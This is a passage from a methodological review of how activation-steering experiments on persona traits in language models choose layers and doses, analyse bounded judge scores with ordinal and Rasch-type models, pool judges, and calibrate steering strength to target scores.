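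Zeng and colleagues rank traits by their average gain over all candidate layers, so they don't have to choose a best layer. But the average depends on which layers are candidates. A trait that gains 50 points at one layer and nothing at four others averages 10, exactly at their cutoff for "steerable", and one more ineffective layer would lower it to 8.3. They added layers 30 and 35 partway through, so some traits have five candidates and others six or seven. They report that this changed some gains by a few points but didn't change any labels.

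### Choosing before the model writes anything

Generating and judging thousands of answers takes a lot of computation, so some methods try to predict the best layer. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2025) adds a tiny dose at each layer and measures how the next-token probabilities change. It combines three measures into a total for each layer, namely the distance between the old and new probabilities, their KL divergence (another measure of how much they differ), and how often the most likely token changes. The layer with the largest total gets a weight of 0.8 during steering, and a layer chosen separately for each prompt gets 0.2.

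This test finds layers where the output is sensitive to the vector, but the change may not be toward the trait. Bhandari and colleagues also use a vector of the same length at every layer, so the relative dose is larger where activations are shorter. The test may therefore favor early layers.

*TopoSteer* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) scores each layer using only the activations used to build the vector. After standardising the activations, it treats the difference between each pair of contrasting examples as a point in space. The layer's score is the length of the shortest network of lines connecting all its points. An earlier method, LayerNavigator, gives higher scores to layers where the two groups of examples separate cleanly and the differences point the same way.

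The two criteria can select entirely different layers. For conscientiousness in Qwen2.5-3B, LayerNavigator selected layers 21 to 23, and the model gave the desired answer with 51.6 percent probability. A variant of TopoSteer selected layers 33 to 35 and reached 84.9 percent. Both used α = 1 with the raw vectors, so part of this difference could come from the dose.

Across five models and three numbers of steered layers, the TopoSteer variant that discards the lengths of the differences beat LayerNavigator in 10 of 15 comparisons, tied one and lost four. The main version of TopoSteer won seven, tied one and lost seven. These results fit poorly with the theory behind the method, which holds that those lengths carry useful information. The average probability over the five models was 75.3 percent without steering. With a single steered layer, it was 76.6 percent for a random layer, 77.7 for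 LayerNavigator, 78.0 for the main version and 79.2 for the variant.

Testing layers by steering them still worked better. Nguyen and colleagues compared the main version of TopoSteer with a method from Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, which learns from steered test runs to choose layers for each input. That method averaged 81.3 percent, against 78.9 for TopoSteer, but took 15.9 minutes instead of 8.4. Nelwan and Wicaksono also found that steering one fixed set of several layers makes outputs incoherent for inputs that are already saturated. The best layer on average can therefore be a bad choice for many individual questions.

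The layer may matter less in other designs. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, saw no systematic differences when they varied the layer in Llama 3.3 70B. They steered only at the last token of the prompt, and in their main test the model had to pick five of ten statements about itself. Such a coarse measure could miss moderate differences between layers. They also give no figures for the comparison.

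Raj used answer probabilities to choose layers, and Nguyen and colleagues used them to evaluate layers they had already chosen. Persona experiments instead use a judge to score free text. Raj also generated text with the chosen settings and had a judge score it from 0 to 4. Sycophancy averaged 1.35 with negative steering, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with positive steering. Average hallucination rose from 1.86 without steering to about 2.08 with steering in either direction. A layer that works for multiple choice can therefore fail for the open-ended answers that a dose-response curve summarises.

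### The luck in a best setting

The highest average in a sweep tends to be too high, because a setting can rank first partly through favorable noise. If several settings have the same true average and their measured averages have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ, the highest measured average will on average exceed the true one by 0.56σ with two settings, 1.16σ with five and 1.97σ with 25.

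Zeng and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B at 25 steered settings per trait, combining five layers with five nonzero coefficients, with about 200 answers per setting. Their average standard deviation of 15.1 gives each setting's mean score a standard error (σ) of 1.07 points if the answers are independent. If all 25 settings were equally effective, the highest mean would then overestimate the true effect by 2.1 points on average. At their largest standard deviation, 44.2, the overestimate would be 6.1 points. It is smaller if one setting is clearly better than the rest. If the best layer varies by question, both σ and the overestimate are larger than calculated here.

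*The Steerable Self* reports that steering small Llama models raised mean judge scores for the Big Five traits by about 25 percent "at the optimal layer". If the same answers were used to choose that layer and to measure the rise, the figure is probably somewhat too high. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) discloses a similar choice between two layers of Gemma-2-27B. It kept the layer where the model resisted steering more often, which is the effect it studies. For Llama-3.3-70B, it acknowledges that choosing a layer after seeing favorable outcomes could introduce bias, though the layer was chosen before the main experiments.

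Choosing the layer and coefficient on one set of questions and measuring the effect on another gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen setting's average, because the luck that raised its average on the first set does not carry over to new questions. This average may be lower than the best setting's true average, since the selection sometimes picks the wrong setting. Generating new answers to the original questions is not enough, because the chosen setting may work unusually well on those questions.

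Raj's held-out test suggests that the bias can be small. Across 109 chosen settings, the average gain in answer probability was 0.125 on the validation examples and 0.124 on new ones. Gains in judge scores could well shrink more, because they depend on randomly sampled text and answer probabilities do not. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, the trained controller's lead over ordinary steering fell by only about one point in each model on new questions (from 33.2 to 32.1 in Llama, for example), but they chose only the strength, not the layer.

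On new data, chosen settings keep their intended effect more often than they stay within limits on side effects, because the search favors strong settings that barely meet those limits. Raj required accuracy on three benchmarks to fall by no more than a set amount, using the pessimistic end of a confidence interval. With a limit of one percentage point, 23 of 24 chosen settings still had the intended effect on new data, but only nine also stayed within the limit. With a limit of three points, 40 of 55 did both. Raj notes that the wide confidence intervals may explain some of the failures at the strictest limit.

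Fixing the layer in advance avoids the bias but can put one of the compared methods at a disadvantage. Jin and colleagues used layer 20 for every method in every model. For Llama-3.1-8B, *Persona Vectors* had found layer 16 most effective, and Raj's choices were all between layers 12 and 16. Ordinary steering did worst in that model, and the controller had its largest lead there, so some of the lead may come from the choice of layer. Using one method's vectors to choose the layer can also favor that method. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) picks a block of five layers this way and discloses a mild bias toward the method that supplied the vectors.

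### Comparing traits at their best layers

Traits are already hard to rank because each has its own rubric, and picking the best layer separately for each trait adds two more problems. The best layer is chosen partly by luck, which inflates the gain more for traits with noisier scores or more candidate layers. In the calculation for Zeng and colleagues' grid, this inflation would be 2.1 points for a typical trait but 6.1 for the noisiest, enough to reorder traits with similar gains. The dose also changes with the layer, so α = 2.5 may produce very different displacements at layer 15 for one trait and layer 25 for another.

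A best-layer ranking also favors traits with a narrow peak. If one trait gains 50 points at a single layer and nothing at four others, while another gains 30 at all five, the first leads by 20 points at its best layer and trails by 20 on average. Which trait is more steerable therefore depends on whether the layer can be tuned. If it can, the best-layer comparison is the relevant one. With a fixed layer, what matters is how the traits compare at that layer.

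The best layer also does not show where the model represents a trait. In the invented table, the same trait peaks at layer 16 or layer 20 depending on the coefficient. If one trait peaks at layer 16 and another at layer 20, the difference may therefore reflect only how close each curve is to its ceiling.

Using the same layer only partly solves the first two problems. For example, Zeng and colleagues steered every pair of traits at layer 20 and compared each trait's score with its highest score under its own vector. If that maximum comes from the whole grid, it is partly inflated by chance and may come from another layer. A trait that peaks at layer 25 could then score lower at layer 20 even without the second vector, and that difference would count toward the 20-point drop that defines a collapse. Measuring each trait alone at layer 20 and α = 2.5, on the same questions as the pair, would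 isolate the effect of adding the second vector.

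## Analyses that fit a bounded, ordinal score

Slopes and gains mislead mainly because they assume the points on the judge's scale are equally spaced. Ordinal regression uses only the order of the scores and estimates how the odds of reaching each level of the scale change as steering strength increases.

### Ordinal regression on the dose

The data have one row per answer, with its score, the steering coefficient α, the question and the judge. The experimenter first sorts the scores into ordered grades, such as 0–19, 20–39, 40–59, 60–79 and 80–100, since many of the 101 whole numbers would have few answers or none. Standard statistical software then fits

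log-odds of reaching grade k or higher = βα + q + j − c_k

where q is an effect for the question, j is an effect for the judge and c_k is the threshold for grade k. This is the graded response formula with dose, question and judge in place of a single latent value. The software estimates the thresholds along with β, so nobody has to assume that the grades are equally far apart.

Suppose β is 0.8. Each unit of α then multiplies the odds of scoring at or above any given threshold by e^0.8, or about 2.2. If 30 percent of answers to a question score at least 60, one more unit of α raises that share to 49 percent. It would raise a share of 70 percent to 84 percent, and a share of 2 percent to 4 percent. The same β therefore produces rises of about 19, 14 and 2 percentage points.

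*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) recommends this kind of regression for judge models, with a term for whether a person or a model gave the score. That term accounts for a judge who is harsher throughout, but the treatment effect may also be larger or smaller in one judge's scores than in another's, which requires a separate β for each judge. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), which compared expert and language-model ratings of simulated counselling, the differences between counsellors depended on the type of rater for all five outcomes.

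Analysts usually treat the question term q as a random draw from a normal distribution. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) treats its human raters this way, but its outcome is the difference between two ratings, which already assumes equal distances between adjacent ratings. A steering study that fitted an ordinal regression to gains would make the same mistake. In a steering experiment, *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) gives each test item its own starting point but fits a straight line to probability-weighted ratings.

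The regression can fail in several ways:

- If the trait score rises and then falls, a single β averages the two directions. Giving every dose its own coefficient avoids this.
- If questions respond at different doses, β should vary by question as well as q.
- If steering mostly turns refusals into extreme answers, its effect may differ from one threshold to another. Fitting a separate logistic regression at each threshold shows whether one β is enough.
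- If steering makes answers more varied, the assumption of equal latent variance is wrong. Syiem and Velloso describe an extension that also estimates the spread.

If the latent variances differ, an order-preserving change to the latent scale can reverse the ranking of the latent averages, as in the happiness surveys. Assuming equal variances doesn't solve this because, as Oparina and Srisuma point out, it takes for granted that the data can rank the averages.

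It is less clear how often ordinal regression changes a conclusion in practice. Syiem and Velloso reanalysed a virtual-reality experiment in which people had rated nine aspects of workload after one of four kinds of training. Using ordinal regression, they found differences in physical demands (p = 0.019) and stress (p = 0.037), where the original analysis of variance had shown none. But nine ratings with three comparisons each make 27 tests, and about one would fall below 0.05 by chance.

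*Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (2026) predicts that linear and ordinal methods will give similar results for its ratings, because the ratings are not very skewed and fewer than 21 percent fall at either end of the scale. Scores for steered answers often don't meet these conditions. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged answers for evil, for example, nearly all its scores were close to 0 or 100.

### Pooling several judges

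Averaging several judges' scores gives a careless judge as much influence as a careful one. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) instead fits a graded response model to a table of scores with a row for each response and a column for each judge. Each response has one latent value θ, and each judge has its own thresholds and its own discrimination, which measures how sharply its scores change with θ. The model estimates these values from the judges' scores, without human ratings. A statistical penalty pushes the discrimination of uninformative judges toward zero.

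The estimate of θ is roughly an average of the values implied by each judge's score, weighted by the square of that judge's discrimination, so a judge with twice the discrimination counts four times as much, other things being equal. AGORA then converts θ back to an expected score on the original scale. This preserves the order of the responses but restores the ceiling and the uneven spacing, so a steering study of latent expression should use θ without converting it.

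Ahn tested AGORA with five judges on news summaries, dialogue and translations. Its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.556, 0.705 and 0.426, compared with 0.521, 0.672 and 0.416 for a simple average. The advantage grew when the judges agreed unevenly with one another. These correlations support AGORA's ordering of responses but not the spacing of its latent scale. Judges that share a bias could also receive high weights because they agree.

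Many-facet Rasch models are stricter. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses one to compare neighbouring grades c and c + 1:

log(P(c + 1) / P(c)) = θ − ρ − δ − τ_c

Here θ is the quality of the response, ρ the severity of the judge, δ the difficulty of scoring well on the dimension being rated, and τ_c the threshold between the two grades. Every judge has the same discrimination. *Rating the Raters* (2026) explains that this restriction follows the Rasch tradition, in which a poor fit is information about the judges or the rubric, and researchers should not add parameters to remove it.

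Persona traits are a poor fit for the formula's dimensions because the formula gives a response the same θ on every dimension and uses δ only to correct for differences between rubrics. A summary might plausibly have one overall quality, but a flattering answer need not be evil. In *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that assuming a single dimension is a limitation of their model. They also caution that correcting for known biases doesn't prove that θ measures the intended quality.

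Fitting each trait separately avoids the shared θ but loses the common unit. AGORA sets its unit by the spread of θ within each dataset, as Choi and colleagues do. If steering moves one trait by 40 units in responses with a standard deviation of 20, and another by 20 units in responses with a standard deviation of 10, both fits give a gain of 2. Ordinal regression has the same problem because it fixes the spread of the noise, as *Is the treatment beneficial?* (Dey and Dasgupta, 2026) does.

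### Choosing the dose for a requested score

Calibration finds the dose that produces a given score, rather than measuring how far a given dose moves the score. Jin and colleagues did this for seven traits in three models. Their controller's strength setting is called flow time, T, but the procedure works equally well for a steering coefficient.

One study split the 20 questions for each trait into ten for calibration and ten for testing, and measured the mean trait score at 13 strengths from 0 to 3. It then fitted an isotonic curve, which is the curve closest to the measured means that never falls. Wherever the mean falls from one strength to the next, the method replaces both values with their average, and repeats this until no falls remain. For example, means of 5, 22, 18 and 50 at strengths 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 become 5, 20, 20 and 50.

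Joining the fitted points with straight lines lets us invert the curve to find the steering strength for a requested score. A score of 35 is halfway between the fitted scores of 20 and 50, so the strength is 1.25. A score of 20 matches a whole plateau, and the rule is to use the weakest strength on it, 0.5. In this example, scores below 5 or above 50 are unreachable.

Jin and colleagues requested scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 for each trait, which makes 28 requests per model. They fixed the settings before generating ten answers to each test question:

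| Model | Reachable requests | Reachable and coherent (mean of at least 75) | Mean error in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22 | 19 | 6.1 (5.4 to 8.5) |
| Qwen3-8B | 20 | 20 | 6.2 (5.5 to 11.1) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 14 | 13 | 4.7 (4.1 to 8.7) |

The errors cover only reachable requests, and half of Gemma's requests could not be tried, so its lower error doesn't show that it is the most controllable model. The controller only added the trait, so it could not reach scores below the unsteered one. Optimism had one reachable target in each model, and hallucination had none in Gemma. The controller reached a hallucination score of 94.8 there, so the unsteered score on the calibration questions must have been above 80.

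Sycophancy shows how the realised scores compare with the requests:

| Requested score | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.3 | 12.9 | unreachable |
| 40 | 27.6 | 37.1 | 33.0 |
| 60 | 65.4 | 56.3 | 58.0 |
| 80 | 80.8 | 80.5 | 82.9 |

Higher requested scores produced higher measured scores here and for every other trait with more than one reachable target. The largest errors were much bigger than the average errors. A request for 80 on hallucination in Qwen gave 61.3, and a request for 20 in Llama gave 38.3. Errors for the same trait often had the same sign. In Qwen, all three results for evil were too low and all three for impoliteness were too high, which suggests that steering affects scores differently on the test questions than on the calibration questions.

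Calibrating dose against trait score lets researchers compare models without a common unit of dose. To reach a sycophancy score of 40, the controller needed a flow time of 0.38 in Llama and 1.11 in Qwen. Researchers can also compare side effects, such as changes in coherence, fairly at the same trait score. The calibration holds only for the controller version it was measured on. After further training of the Qwen controller, the flow time for a sycophancy score of 60 fell from 1.49 to 0.87.

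Matching scores doesn't guarantee equal trait expression. A 60 for evil and a 60 for sycophancy come from different rubrics. Even on the same rubric, two models may both average 60 when one gives extreme answers 60 percent of the time and the other gives only moderate ones. The judge may also favour one model's style. Katoch and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's odds of preferring a model were about 1.5 times as high when the model came from its own provider, but they give no confidence interval.

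A request controls the average score but not the scores of individual answers. For example, Jin and colleagues show Llama's answers to a user who thinks smartphones have made people worse at handling boredom. At requests of 20, 40, 60 and 80, the answers scored 14.6, 83.4, 85.9 and 84.3.

### Repeating the comparison with other spacings

Researchers who prefer to keep slopes or gains can check whether the results depend on the spacing of the scores. To do this, they replace every score with, say, its square root or its square, recalculate the averages and repeat the comparison. They need to transform the scores before averaging them, because transforming an average ignores the spread of the individual scores.

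A ranking that survives three transformations might still fail under a fourth. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, therefore search for the smallest distortion that overturns a result. If Δ stands for the gaps between neighbouring grades after relabelling, they measure the distortion as

C = SD(Δ) / (largest possible SD of the gaps)

C is 0 when the grades are equally spaced and 1 when the whole range lies between two neighbouring grades. The relabelling is close to linear at C = 0.1 and substantially nonlinear at C = 0.5.

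They applied this to 73 economics papers on wellbeing. Some spacing of the scale points could reverse about 60 percent of the results, but only about 25 percent could be reversed by spacings that were plausible given their experiments on how people use rating scales. Ratios of effects were less robust than signs, and the effect of unemployment relative to that of income varied substantially even under plausible spacings. A claim that one vector is twice as effective as another is therefore probably less well supported than a claim that it is more effective.

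Their range of plausible spacings comes from people and may not fit a judge model. C also depends on the number of grades. Squaring the scores gives a C of 0.32 on a scale with five equally spaced grades, 0.19 with 11 and 0.06 with 101. Applying a limit chosen for an 11-point survey to raw judge scores would therefore allow far more drastic distortions than intended.

The check works better for comparing two models or two layers than for comparing two traits, because each trait's rubric may need its own relabelling. *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) notes that the debate over reversals usually assumes that a single common function maps happiness to answers. The equivalent assumption is reasonable for one judge using one rubric.

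One suitable effect size is the probability that a steered answer outscores an unsteered one, with ties counting as half. Relabelling either trait's scores without changing their order leaves this probability unchanged, so it needs no check against relabelling. Dey and Dasgupta study a similar quantity for medical treatments, the probability that a treated patient does at least as well as the same patient would have done untreated. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one patient, so the answer depends on an assumption about how the two outcomes are related. Steering is easier to study because a model can answer the same question many times with and without the vector, and the experimenter can count how often the steered answer scores higher. The probability measures how well the two sets of scores separate, so once they no longer overlap, it stays at 100 percent however far apart they are.

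### Questions, rubrics and anchors

Some of these problems are easier to prevent than to correct. The experimenter can choose questions whose unsteered answers average between 30 and 60, which leaves room for the score to move in both directions. Some questions will land in that range by chance, so the experimenter should choose questions using one set of answers and measure the baseline on another. The result then applies only to such questions, and there may be very few of them for a trait like evil.

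A rubric can leave more room at the top of the scale by describing several levels of the trait and reserving the highest for behavior more extreme than the strongest dose is likely to produce, rather than assigning 100 to any answer in which the trait is "strongly present". For sycophancy, an intermediate level might be unearned praise, and the top level might be abandoning a plain fact to please the user. A pilot run at the highest dose would show whether many answers still score 100. Scores under the new rubric would not be comparable with published ones.

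Experimenters can link separate latent scales by including the same set of human-graded answers, called anchor responses, in every judging run. If three anchors for sycophancy have latent values of −1, 0 and 1 in one fit and −1.5, 0.5 and 2.5 in another, the second scale is twice the first plus 0.5, so a gain of 1 in the first fit equals a gain of 2 in the second. This requires the anchors to express the same amount of the trait in both fits, and a real study would need many more than three.

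*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) already has suitable data in the 180 responses that people scored without knowing their source. It uses these scores to validate three judges. It compares its multiple-choice and open-ended results only by their overall verdicts because the scales and doses differ.

Linking two traits is harder because the anchors for flattery and cruelty have no latent quantity in common. People would have to compare them directly, for example by judging which of two answers departs further from how a decent assistant would behave. That would put both traits on one scale, but the scale would measure departure from good behavior. If people could not agree on these comparisons, there would be no basis for ranking the two traits by size of effect.

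### One data set analysed several ways

Suppose one judge scores the same trait in two steered models with one five-grade rubric. Each row below covers 200 answers. The counts are invented and closely follow an ordinal regression.

| Model and dose | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, α = 0 | 146 | 30 | 15 | 5 | 4 | 11.4 |
| A, α = 1 | 100 | 46 | 30 | 15 | 9 | 23.4 |
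| A, α = 2 | 54 | 46 | 46 | 30 | 24 | 40.5 |
| B, α = 0 | 9 | 15 | 30 | 46 | 100 | 76.6 |
| B, α = 1 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 22 | 163 | 92.5 |
| B, α = 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 191 | 98.3 |

Slope and ordinal regression agree that steering increases the trait in both models. They also agree that B shows more of it without steering than A does at α = 2. Both conclusions hold at every cutoff, so they survive any relabelling. The analyses disagree about which model responds more to steering:

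| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Slope, in points per unit of α | 14.6 | 10.8 |
| Slope after replacing each score s with s²/100 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| Ordinal regression coefficient β | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Chance that an answer at α = 2 outscores one at α = 0 | 76% | 73% |

The log-odds calculated from the counts reflect the values of β. In model A, the log-odds of scoring at least 50 are −2.0, −1.0 and 0.0 at the three doses. In model B, the log-odds of scoring 100 are 0.0, 1.5 and 3.1. If the answers are independent, the models differ in both slope and β by more than twice the standard error of each difference, but the two differences have opposite signs.

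The slopes become equal if the five grades are worth 0, 17.6, 38.5, 65.7 and 100, a distortion of only 0.15 on Kaiser and Lepinteur's measure.

The ordinal result also depends on the scale chosen for the latent values. *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019) points out that applying the same order-preserving transformation to the latent values and the thresholds leaves the predicted answers unchanged. For example, replacing every latent value and threshold x with −exp(−x/3) fits the counts in the table exactly as well, but on the new scale steering moves model A's average almost three times as far as model B's.
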